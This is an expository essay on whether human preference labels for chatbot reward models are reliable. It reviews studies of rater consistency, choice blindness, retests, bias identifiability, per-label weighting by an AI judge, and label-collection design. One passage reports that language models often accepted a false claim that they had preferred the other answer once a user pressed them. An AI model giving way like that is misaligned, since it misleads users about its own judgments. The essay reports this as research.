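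A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Dividing by the rater's own variance helps with people who score everything near 100, but it can favour raters who ignore differences between requests on the same theme. Suppose one rater gives 100 to every request about self-harm, including a question about prevention, and low scores to most other requests. Their ratio for self-harm is 0. A second rater reads each request closely and gives the self-harm requests scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, with a similar spread in other themes. Their ratio is about 1. The filter would keep the first rater and might remove the second, even though the requests differ in harm.

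This could explain why raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (r = −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take the correlation to mean that unstable raters are more permissive. It could also mean that the measure scores people as stable when they judge a whole subject harmful without looking at the request.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and classed the request as harmful if most of their scores were above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, reversed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), while drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. The headline figure may combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The researchers don't report how many verdicts would change after removing a random half of the raters, which would be the natural comparison.

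Removing one half would shift the average rating by only about 6.6 points, not the roughly 13 that the paper reports, because 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves.

More encouragingly for people who use these labels, the average ratio was significantly below 1, so most raters' scores followed the subject of the requests to some extent. Random answers wouldn't do this. Ghafouri and colleagues have shown that some scores are very unreliable, and checking for this is sensible. But they haven't shown that most labels don't reflect a preference, or that removing their "inconsistent" raters would make a dataset more accurate.

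### What does it mean to miss a swap?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when their choice has been switched. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had picked and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, without telling them.

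Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. For example, one person chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

However, the explanations suggest that many people remembered something about their real choice. Of the 200 explanations, 34.5% described the answer the person had originally chosen, 21% described the swapped one, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. (Language models did most of this sorting.) Some people may have noticed the swap but not thought it worth mentioning. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

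Missing a swap shows that a person's explanation can be a poor guide to why they chose something, but they may still have had a preference when they chose. They may have missed the swap because they had read two unfamiliar answers, perhaps quickly, and the explanation page showed only one of them. To test the original preference, Wu would have had to show people both answers again and ask them to choose.

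According to Wu, earlier studies found that people notice 33–50% of swaps in their answers about moral attitudes, compared with 13% in their choices between faces. This fits the idea that preferences between chatbot answers are weaker than moral convictions, though moral convictions may also be easier to remember. Wu also cites studies in which people carried a swapped preference over into later choices. These findings suggest that believing you chose something can help create a preference for it, and they are the best support in this literature for the constructive view.

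Wu also tested 15 language models as replacements for human raters. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Unlike the people, the models could look back at the whole conversation. When DeepSeek-R1's first reply contained only its choice, without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Models accepted the other answer far more often when Wu told them it was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was then 91.4% across 13 models. None of these models is among the strongest today, so the exact rates are out of date.

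### How much do unstable labels matter to a reward model?

In a third experiment, Wu trained two small reward models on Anthropic's dataset of about 160,000 comparisons after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy on test pairs changed much less, and with 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points.

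In the standard choice model, if raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reward difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. After a random 20% of labels are reversed, A wins 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the difference falls to 0.75. The difference has almost halved, but A still ranks first, so halving the difference doesn't mean that half the information about the ranking has been lost.

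The rankings do eventually suffer. With half the labels reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although the model's scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. Wu also found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward differences did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Preferences are probably least settled on these close calls, but a rater with a weak preference would get only some of the labels wrong, so the experiment exaggerates the harm from indecision. It better represents a shared bias that pushes raters the same way on close calls.

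None of these percentages follows from the human experiment. Wu swapped the answers after people had recorded their choices, so failing to notice a swap doesn't make the original label wrong. Retesting raters is a better way to find out how often they contradict themselves.

### Do people choose the same answer again?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes a small retest of preference comparisons. People compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

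They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction but not significant with so few comparisons. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same", which is a smaller change than preferring the other answer.

Under the standard choice model, someone who picks their favourite answer 80% of the time will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A rate of 68% can therefore reflect a real preference, and doesn't mean that a third of the labels are meaningless. But a single label is a poor indication of how strong that preference is.

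A single retest can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference. Suppose 20% of answers change between two sessions. This could happen if 40% of people have no preference and choose between two answers at random while everyone else is perfectly consistent, or if everyone has a preference but follows it only 89% of the time. Over ten sessions, about 40% of people would change their answer at least once in the first case, compared with about 70% in the second.

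Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, all but five of the 52 people analysed changed an answer at least once. Participants went against their usual choice 12–14% of the time in controversial cases, but 1% of the time or less in clear ones.

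People seem to have weak preferences rather than none. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained, and found that people changed their answers more often when these weights made the two patients nearly equal. People also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, so haste is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. Consistency varied widely between people, though, and some were no more consistent than chance on some of the controversial cases.

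How consistent raters are also depends on the type of question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two answers were, and gave highly consistent scores when the same pair returned much later in reverse order. Judging similarity is closer to answering a factual question than deciding who should get a kidney is. Since raters can be consistent over time, their instability on harder questions is probably not just carelessness.

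### Three standards for a correct label

If preferences range from settled to almost absent, developers need to decide what would make a label correct. The table gives three possible standards and what each implies for the three biases:

| Correct label | Framing effect | Illusion of control | Projection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer that survives rewording | An answer that changes with the wording isn't a correct label | A false belief goes unnoticed if the rater holds it under every wording | A mood goes unnoticed if it affects every wording equally |
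| The answer after reflection and full information | The correct answer is the one the rater gives after considering both wordings | The rater must know what the action really causes | The rater must know what they will want later |
| The distribution of answers over fair wordings | Every fair wording counts, and relying on just one is the error | A shared false belief shifts the whole distribution | A shared mood shifts the whole distribution |

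The easiest standard to test is whether an answer stays the same when the question is reworded, but this only detects framing effects. A driver under the illusion of control, who is sure that skill will get them safely into a narrow gap, will say so however the question is worded. Developers also have to avoid rewordings that give raters new information, since a sensible person should respond to that. And when an answer does change, developers using this standard have to reject both versions and are left without a replacement.

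People can reach a settled preference on reflection. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, everyone who saw the totals chose the better combination. It is hard to deny that the people who saw the gambles separately also wanted more money, and that the presentation obscured which combination was better. A framing effect can therefore distort a settled preference, at least when one option is better in every respect.

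The disease problem has no such solution. Someone who reads both versions learns that they are equivalent but can still reasonably choose either the certain option or the gamble. Their final answer might depend on which argument they heard last, in which case reflection would have created their preference rather than uncovered one they already had.

For the illusion of control, full information is clearly the right standard, because there is a fact about what the driver's steering can achieve. The standard is harder to apply to projection bias, because knowing about a future mood doesn't always help people imagine it. If a chatbot has changed someone's tastes, as in the example of Alice and the junk food, there may be two well-informed answers, one from before the change and one from after.

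The distribution standard suits matters of taste, where informed people still waver. It doesn't require a hidden true answer. If a rater picks A under three-quarters of the fair wordings, "A, three times out of four" correctly describes their preference. But someone has to decide which wordings are fair and how much each one counts. In the disease problem, if the two wordings count equally, 47% choose the certain option (the average of 72% and 22%). If three-quarters of the forms use the lives-saved wording, the share rises to about 60%, so the certain option becomes the majority choice.

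Developers could extend the same idea from wordings to moods, but they would first have to decide what the label is for. In the earlier example, an even mix of hurried and calm raters chose the detailed answer 53% of the time, which is a fair summary for a chatbot that people use equally in both moods. For a chatbot that people use only when calm, the hurried raters' labels would still be errors.

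## Can more labels or a better statistical model remove the error?

Once a developer has decided what a label should record, the easiest remedies to try keep the same question and raters. The developer can pay for more labels and hope the errors average out, or analyse the existing labels with a model that allows for bias. More labels reduce random error, but if raters share an error, more labels make the wrong result look more certain. A better model can remove some shared errors, but usually only with information that the labels don't contain.

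### Asking more people the same question

Suppose a post is a close call. Under one wording, each rater answers "harmful" with probability 0.55, and under an equivalent wording with probability 0.45. Raters answer independently, and the developer keeps the majority's answer:

| Raters per form | Majority says "harmful", first wording | Majority says "harmful", second wording | Chance that the two majorities differ |
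|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% | 54% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 74% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A single rater's verdict is close to a coin toss under either wording, but with 1,001 raters the wording determines the verdict almost every time. By adding raters, the developer has removed nearly all the random error but not the effect of the form's wording.

Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result, is often used to defend majority voting. It says that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors usually see the same evidence, so their votes aren't independent in the way the theorem requires. Raters who read the same form are in a similar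 position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which even very large groups remain fallible.

Checking how often raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem. In this example, two raters with the same form agree 50.5% of the time, and two raters with different forms agree 49.5% of the time. A developer would need tens of thousands of pairs to detect this difference, even though a difference this small is enough to decide the majority verdict.

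Pooling labels works better when opinion is less evenly split. If the probability of an annotator answering "harmful" were 0.80 under one wording and 0.70 under the other, a majority of 101 annotators would say "harmful" under both. A developer who needs only a yes or no could then ignore the wording, but one who trains a model to predict the share of people who object would still be 10 percentage points off under one wording or the other. So a shared error does most of its harm on borderline items, for which developers are also most likely to buy extra labels.

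### Which errors cancel in a comparison?

Preference comparisons can remove some shared errors because the standard choice model uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). Suppose answer A is really worth 2 and answer B is worth 1, with β = 1:

| Effect of the bias | Apparent value of A | Apparent value of B | Difference | Raters who pick A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Raises both by 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
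| Raises B by 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Raises B by 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |

A cheerful mood that makes every answer look better doesn't affect the choice between A and B, and neither does a famous company's name above both answers. Instructions that make refusals seem safe do affect it if only B is a refusal. The reward model will learn the extra 2 points as part of B's value, and more data won't help. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the difference in the last row would run from about −1.4 to −0.6. With 10,000 labels, it would run from about −1.04 to −0.96, so the developer would be much more confident in an estimate with the wrong sign.

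Projection bias also cancels if the rater's state changes the value of both answers equally. The hurried rater from earlier chose wrongly because hurry made only the detailed answer less appealing. If hurry had lowered the value of both answers by 6 points, the rater would have chosen correctly.

Overestimating control by the same amount for two options can still change which one seems better. Suppose a student compares two study plans, worth 10 and 5 if they stick to them and nothing if they give up. The student has a 30% chance of sticking to the first and a 70% chance of sticking to the second, so the plans are worth 3 and 3.5 on average. If the student overestimates their willpower and adds 30 percentage points to both chances, the plans seem to be worth 6 and 5. The same error adds 3 to the first plan and only 1.5 to the second, because success is worth more in the first.

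Comparisons may avoid this kind of error when the rater can see the results. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that someone comparing two completed robot runs doesn't need to predict what the robot's actions will lead to, whereas someone demonstrating a route does. But this holds only if the rater judges just what is in the clip. Dandekar and colleagues and Marklund and Van Roy assume that raters also imagine what the robot will do next, in which case a false belief can still affect the comparison.

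### Different goals can explain the same choices

When a bias doesn't cancel, the developer might hope to estimate it from the labels and subtract it. The simplest model would add a term b for the bias:

P(A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + b)

If 73% of raters pick A, the reward difference could be 1 with no bias, or −1 with a bias of 2 towards A. Both give the same probability, so a million more comparisons of these answers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

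Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

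Some of these pairs are absurd. The person might want nothing and act that way out of habit. They might be perfectly rational and want to perform each action for its own sake, or perfectly irrational and hate everything they do. Another pair reverses both the person's real reward and their planner, so the person always works against the opposite of what they really want. The standard choice model has the same symmetry, since a reward difference of 1 with β = 1 gives the same probability as a difference of −1 with β = −1.

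Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify the real pair of reward and planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner together. By this measure, the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the real one because reversing a pair takes very little code.

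They also argue, less formally, that a sensible account of a person must be longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is in different situations, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct account is very short, but they would have to know the correct account already to do so.

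In their poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob, who is betting confidently, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

We can find out by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she has the same goal in both hands and acts sensibly when the facts are clear. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and observation alone can't supply them. But people routinely agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions, and a developer can build some of them into a model.

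### Assumptions and data that break the tie

One approach is to consider only a short list of possible biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assumed that a person might have false beliefs, act with some randomness, or give in to temptation when a reward is close. Their system estimated the person's preferences and biases together. In one example, someone went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A system that ignored temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The system that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because a shop may have tempted them on the way on both doughnut trips.

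A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on how much randomness the system assumed at the start. The list of biases also has to include the right one. In another example, a person who takes a long detour may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing it is closed. A system that doesn't allow for false beliefs would miss the second explanation.

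Another approach is to learn the bias from data without naming it in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A system that assumes the student can't resist short-term pleasures might infer that they enjoy writing all night. A system that learned how the student plans might instead discover that they underestimate how long tasks take.

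Learning a bias still requires assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that each person has the same biases in similar tasks. Different combinations of goals and biases could still explain the same behaviour, so they tried two ways to choose between them. One was to train the system on thousands of tasks with the person's goal included in the data. The other was to start from the assumption that people act almost perfectly, then have the system adjust it to fit their behaviour.

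They tested the methods on 12 types of simulated people moving around grids with 14 squares on each side. Some were overconfident, meaning that they believed the most likely result of each move was more likely than it was. This table shows how much of the maximum reward a planner could earn by using the inferred rewards, and how well each method predicted an overconfident person's moves on new grids:

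| What the system assumed or learned | Reward, average of all 12 types | Reward, overconfident | Reward, overconfident with random errors | Moves predicted, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% | 61.6% |
| Assumed random errors only | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 60.1% |
| Learned the bias from tasks with known goals | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% | 61.8% |
| Learned the bias, starting near perfect planning | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% | 63.7% |
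| Learned the bias without either aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.8% |

The last row shows the identification problem in practice. The system with the fewest assumptions best predicted what people would do but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. A developer who chose between these methods by accuracy on new labels would therefore choose the worst one. This matters for reward models because developers often judge them by how well they predict raters' choices.

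The two methods with extra help did well on average, but their results for overconfident people were mixed. Assuming perfect planning worked slightly better than either method for overconfident people who made no random errors, but very badly for those who did. For both groups, knowing people's goals in 7,000 other tasks gave worse results than assuming that people start out nearly rational.

Part of the loss came from the neural network that Shah and colleagues used to represent planning. For people who planned perfectly, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, about 10 percentage points more than the network-based methods. The researchers concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks should reduce the loss, but no network can make up for a missing assumption about what people want.

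In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that using the wrong model of a person did far more harm than the person's irrationality itself. Hong and colleagues contrived a worst case in which a tiny error in the model ruins the inferred reward. They also tested a more ordinary case with ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways.

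Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate these players, then used a mixture of near-perfect play and imitation as the system's model of a person. As the mixture became more like the real players, the system's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. The experiment showed no sign that a slightly wrong model could ruin the estimate.

This helps developers who already have a fairly accurate model, but it doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the behaviour, and their system had to infer just one number, the position of the landing pad. They could also check its answer because they knew where the pad was. A developer usually has no such check for a comparison between two essays.

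### Fitting one β to each person or type of label

A more modest remedy is to keep the standard choice model but measure how reliable people are. In a calibration test, Ghosal and colleagues tell people what to value and see how often their feedback follows it. They then choose the β that makes this feedback most probable and use it to interpret feedback about unknown preferences.

For example, suppose one calibration answer is worth 1 point more than another, and raters pick it 60% of the time. The best estimate of β is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If raters later prefer one new answer to another 60% of the time, the developer can conclude that it is worth about 1 point more. With β left at 1, the developer would have estimated a difference of only 0.41 points.

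Setting β too high is usually more dangerous than setting it too low. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks an answer whose true reward is 2 points lower. The probability of this mistake is 12% if β = 1, but 0.25% if β = 3. A system that assumes β = 3 will therefore treat the mistake as strong evidence that the worse answer is better.

In simulations on a coloured grid, Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β helped even when people had two systematic biases: they paid too little attention to the future and focused too much on the most intense moments. Behaviour based on the inferred reward was scored on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is no better than random. Fitting β lowered the score from 0.37 to 0.11, compared with 0.05 for a system that knew the exact biases.

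Fitting β did not help with optimism, a bias closer to the illusion of control. The best β varied with what the optimistic person wanted, so a value fitted on one task did not work well on another. When the optimism was strong, no combination of β and reward reproduced the person's behaviour.

A small test with seven real people produced similar results for random-looking errors. The participants controlled a figure that sometimes slipped, and also compared finished routes. Using a separate β improved what the system learned from their demonstrations, but made little difference for the comparisons, because people already answered those almost perfectly.

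A single positive β can stretch or shrink the differences between answers but can't reverse them. If three-quarters of raters choose the worse answer because of its wording, the learned difference is −1.1 with β = 1 and −2.2 with β = 0.5, so the worse answer ranks first in both cases. Measuring β separately for comparisons and demonstrations, or for each rater, would help if some types of feedback or some raters were more reliable than others, but not if the same wording misled everyone.

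### Giving each label its own β

Horter and colleagues try to solve this by changing β from one label to the next. Their method has four steps:

1. An AI judge looks at the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
2. A formula converts D into a value for β: β = logistic(k(θ − D)). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β changes around it.
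3. The reward model trains on the labels as usual, but with each label's own β in the standard choice model.
4. The developers fine-tune a language model with the resulting rewards.

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of logistic(3), or about 0.95, and a label with D = 0.8 gets logistic(−3), or about 0.05. When the reward model scores both answers equally, the first label has about 20 times as much effect on the scores as the second.

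Suppose three raters pick a biased answer and one picks the sound answer. The table shows the reward difference that a model would learn from these four labels if training continued until it fitted them as well as possible:

| Treatment of the labels | β for the sound choice | β for the three biased choices | Learned advantage of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
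| Same lower β for all | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Judge correctly identifies the biased choices | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Judge gets the choices the wrong way round | 0.05 | 0.95 | −4.9 |

The method can therefore give one good label more weight than three bad ones combined, but only if a rater provides that good label. If all four raters had picked the biased answer, a low β would have reduced the weight of their labels without reversing them, and the reward model would still have learned the wrong order, only more slowly. If the judge is wrong, its correction makes the original error worse.

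Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about biases. One set, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and overconfidence. The other comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4o to fill in the details of 30,000 management decisions. Each decision has two versions with a small difference meant to produce a bias. In one example, a manager must choose how much of a budget to spend on a new service, and one version starts with a question about whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

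No human raters took part in the main experiments. For each question, Horter and colleagues simulated the three-to-one mix of biased and sound choices mentioned earlier. They left out stereotyping, which left 29 biases in the larger set, including framing. After training, they tested how often the language model picked the sound answer:

| Model | Larger set | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.4% | about 41% |
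| Fine-tuned with β = 1 | about 2% | about 10% |
| Fine-tuned with a separate β for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did about as badly as β = 1. The gain on the larger set is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The method also improved a second language model, and it did not significantly lower the first model's score on a separate test of truthfulness. When Horter and colleagues raised the share of biased labels from three in four to five in six, the success rate on the larger set fell to 53.5%, still far above the 1.8% for the fixed β.

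The BRU result is less impressive than it looks. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The method kept the biased labels from lowering the model's score far below that, but it didn't teach the model to answer these questions well. With only 21 test questions, the improvement over the model before fine-tuning also wasn't statistically significant.

A more basic problem is that the useful information came from the judge. Every question in the main experiments had three biased labels and one sound one, so the labels alone could only teach the model to prefer biased answers. The judge for BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. A developer with a judge that accurate could use it to label the answers instead of human raters. The method would be more useful where raters know something that the judge doesn't, but these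 experiments didn't test that.

The judge for the larger set, a small Mistral model, was right 82.2% of the time after Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where its scores were reversed. The results depended largely on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the fine-tuned model picked the sound answer at least 80 percentage points more often than with a fixed β. For the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most 1 percentage point.

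Horter and colleagues are somewhat reassured that poor judges did no further harm, but the model trained with a fixed β was already choosing the sound answer less than 2% of the time, so it had almost no room to get worse. A bad judge could do much more damage to labels that were mostly right. When they added random noise to the judge's scores, the helpful changes to β were still larger on average than the harmful ones. But a judge's errors may be systematic. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models, so a judge may approve a biased label because it has the same bias.

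The judge also has to recognise a biased choice, not just a tricky question. When Horter and colleagues based β only on whether the question was likely to cause bias, the success rate on BRU fell to 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. This makes sense, because the same β then applied to the good and bad labels for each question.

Removing the error may be possible for the gambler's fallacy, where one answer is wrong, but it is much harder for matters of opinion. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting an AI system decide which stated preferences are real. They reply that they reinterpret people's choices only where long-established experiments show that people choose less rationally. Such experiments can show that a group is biased without identifying which members are biased.

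In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme under one wording and 22% under the other. Perhaps 22 of every 72 people who chose it under the first wording would have chosen it under either. Someone who sees only their labels can't tell those 22 from the other 50, and a low β would give less weight to all 72 labels. To separate the two groups, the developer would need to know how the same people answer the other version.

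## Which ways of collecting labels reduce the error?

Changes to how developers collect labels, such as showing raters both versions of a question, can prevent errors or at least show how large they are. Researchers have tested some of these changes on real labelling tasks, but mostly against framing effects and similar problems of task design.

### Testing the form first

Survey researchers may spend weeks or months on a questionnaire before they use it. They ask a few people to explain what each question means to them, a method called cognitive interviewing. They then try the questionnaire on a small group to see how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". A developer who did the same with a labelling form might learn that half the raters think "harmful" covers only physical injury, and could fix the form before paying for 10,000 labels.

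Eckman and colleagues also recommend plain language and definitions inside the question, because people taking surveys often don't click on links to definitions. They knew of no research on whether this improves labels, so the case for it comes from surveys. Pilot tests do little about framing effects. Both versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem are easy to understand, so interviewing people about either version alone would probably reveal no problem.

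A "don't know" button gives raters with no opinion an alternative to making one up. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the raters had this option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same, so the button seems harmless but won't remove many made-up opinions. Prompts to slow down and test items with known answers help against carelessness, but wording or mood can still sway a careful rater.

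Hiding the system's name from raters takes even less effort. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' impressions of a chatbot changed according to whether it had met their expectations, not how well it had performed. Raters who don't know which company built a model can't judge it by their expectations of that company.

### Balanced wordings and random order

If a developer can't find a neutral wording, they can use several equivalent ones and give each to a random share of the raters. The majority verdict on the earlier post depended on the wording. Splitting the raters evenly between the wordings would bring the share who call it harmful close to 50%, which is a fair description of a borderline post. The main drawback is the work of writing equivalent wordings.

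The order of items also affects labels. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, found that labels in three crowdsourced datasets depended on the previous item. A poor item sometimes lowered the next item's score and sometimes raised it. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jacob Beck and others in which raters were less likely to flag tweets that came later in the task. The experiment couldn't show whether this was because the raters were tired, bored or more experienced.

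Showing each rater the items in a separate random order stops these effects from always falling on the same items. Suppose a very hateful post makes raters 10 percentage points less likely to flag the next one. If everyone sees the same sequence, the next post's flag rate falls by the full 10 points. If each rater sees 50 posts in a random order, only about one rater in 50 sees that post right after the hateful one, so its flag rate falls by just 0.2 points on average.

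However, randomising doesn't remove a general decline. If the share of flagged posts falls steadily from 40% to 30% during a session, random order spreads the decline evenly across the posts, but the average is still 35% rather than 40%. Shorter sessions might help if tiredness is the cause. Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item to label by how much it is expected to improve the model. A developer who randomises may therefore have to pay for more labels.

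### A small audit

Most datasets don't contain the information needed to measure these effects. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why raters disagree about offensive language, had to leave out item order, the set-up of the task and whether raters agreed with themselves. A small audit during collection could provide data on all three.

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 items with five labels each. For 200 randomly chosen items, the developer collects five labels per item under one wording and five more, from other raters, under an equivalent wording. A week later, the same raters judge 100 of these items again, half with the wording they saw before and half with the other. The second wording and the repeats each add 1,000 labels, which together raise the cost of labelling by about 20%.

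| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The average label differs between the two wordings | The wording pushes many raters the same way, so more raters won't remove the error |
| The averages match, but raters change more labels when the wording changes than when it stays the same | The wording pushes different raters in different directions, which matters most for a model of individual tastes |
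| Raters change many labels, and just as often with the same wording | Preferences are weak, or raters are careless |
| Labels shift in one direction over the week with the same wording | Raters have gained experience, changed their standards or reacted to recent events |
| Hardly anything changes | Labels are stable, though all the raters may share a false belief |

If about 30% of labels are positive, the 1,000 labels per wording give a simple 95% margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between wordings. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the 6.7 points between Kern and colleagues' layouts, though the real margin is again somewhat wider. For the repeats, suppose raters change 15% of their labels when the wording stays the same and 25% when it changes. The wording then accounts for about 10 points, with a margin of about 5.

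Without the comparison with unchanged wording, which Ghafouri and colleagues lacked, the developer would attribute the whole 25% to the wording. Raters may remember and repeat their first answers, so the audit will probably make preferences look more stable than they are. A developer should also record each label's position in the session, to separate the effects of order from those of wording.

### Making answers fit the algorithm's assumptions

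Even a clear and balanced question can produce misleading labels if raters answer it in a way the algorithm wasn't designed for. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get raters to give answers that fit the algorithm.

One study used a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching a goal and 1 for each coin, and loses 1 for each move. Raters compared clips of a few moves. One algorithm might assume that raters add up the points in each clip (the partial return model). Another might assume that they judge how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible moves (the regret model).

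For example, suppose the van starts 10 moves from the goal. In clip A it makes three moves, picks up a coin and ends up 11 moves away, for −2 points. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal, for −3 points. A rater who adds up points prefers A. But the best possible total after clip A is −2 + 50 − 11 = 37, compared with −3 + 50 − 7 = 40 after clip B. A rater who judges the decisions therefore prefers B by 3 points and, with β = 1, picks it 95% of the time. If the algorithm treats this rater as adding up points, and is given the other rewards, it will estimate that a coin is worth −3 points.

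Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught everyone the rules and the points, then tried three changes:

1. **Showing the calculation.** The screen gave each clip's partial return or regret, without telling raters to use it.
2. **Training.** Raters learned to calculate one of these numbers, then practised with feedback.
3. **Changing the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", raters saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

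The table shows whether answers moved significantly towards the intended model, compared with a control group:

| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the calculation | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, labelling another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

Showing raters the calculated numbers works, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the rewards and wouldn't need raters. Training is more practical, but it takes time and can be tiring. In the test with a second game, raters trained to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to add up points. The regret group also had less room to improve, because even untrained raters' answers already fitted the regret model fairly well.

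Changing the question put to raters is easy, but the effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted raters to consider where the van ended up, including any good or bad luck. The answers didn't move significantly towards that preference model, but they did move significantly towards regret. The tests treat each label as independent, but groups of only nine or ten people supplied all the labels, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

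### Better measurement, or steering?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That distinction is easy to maintain in the game because everyone had learned the same points, so the researchers could check whether an algorithm recovered those points from the labels well enough to play almost perfectly. The changed labels helped in most comparisons, so they were better measurements of what the raters had learned.

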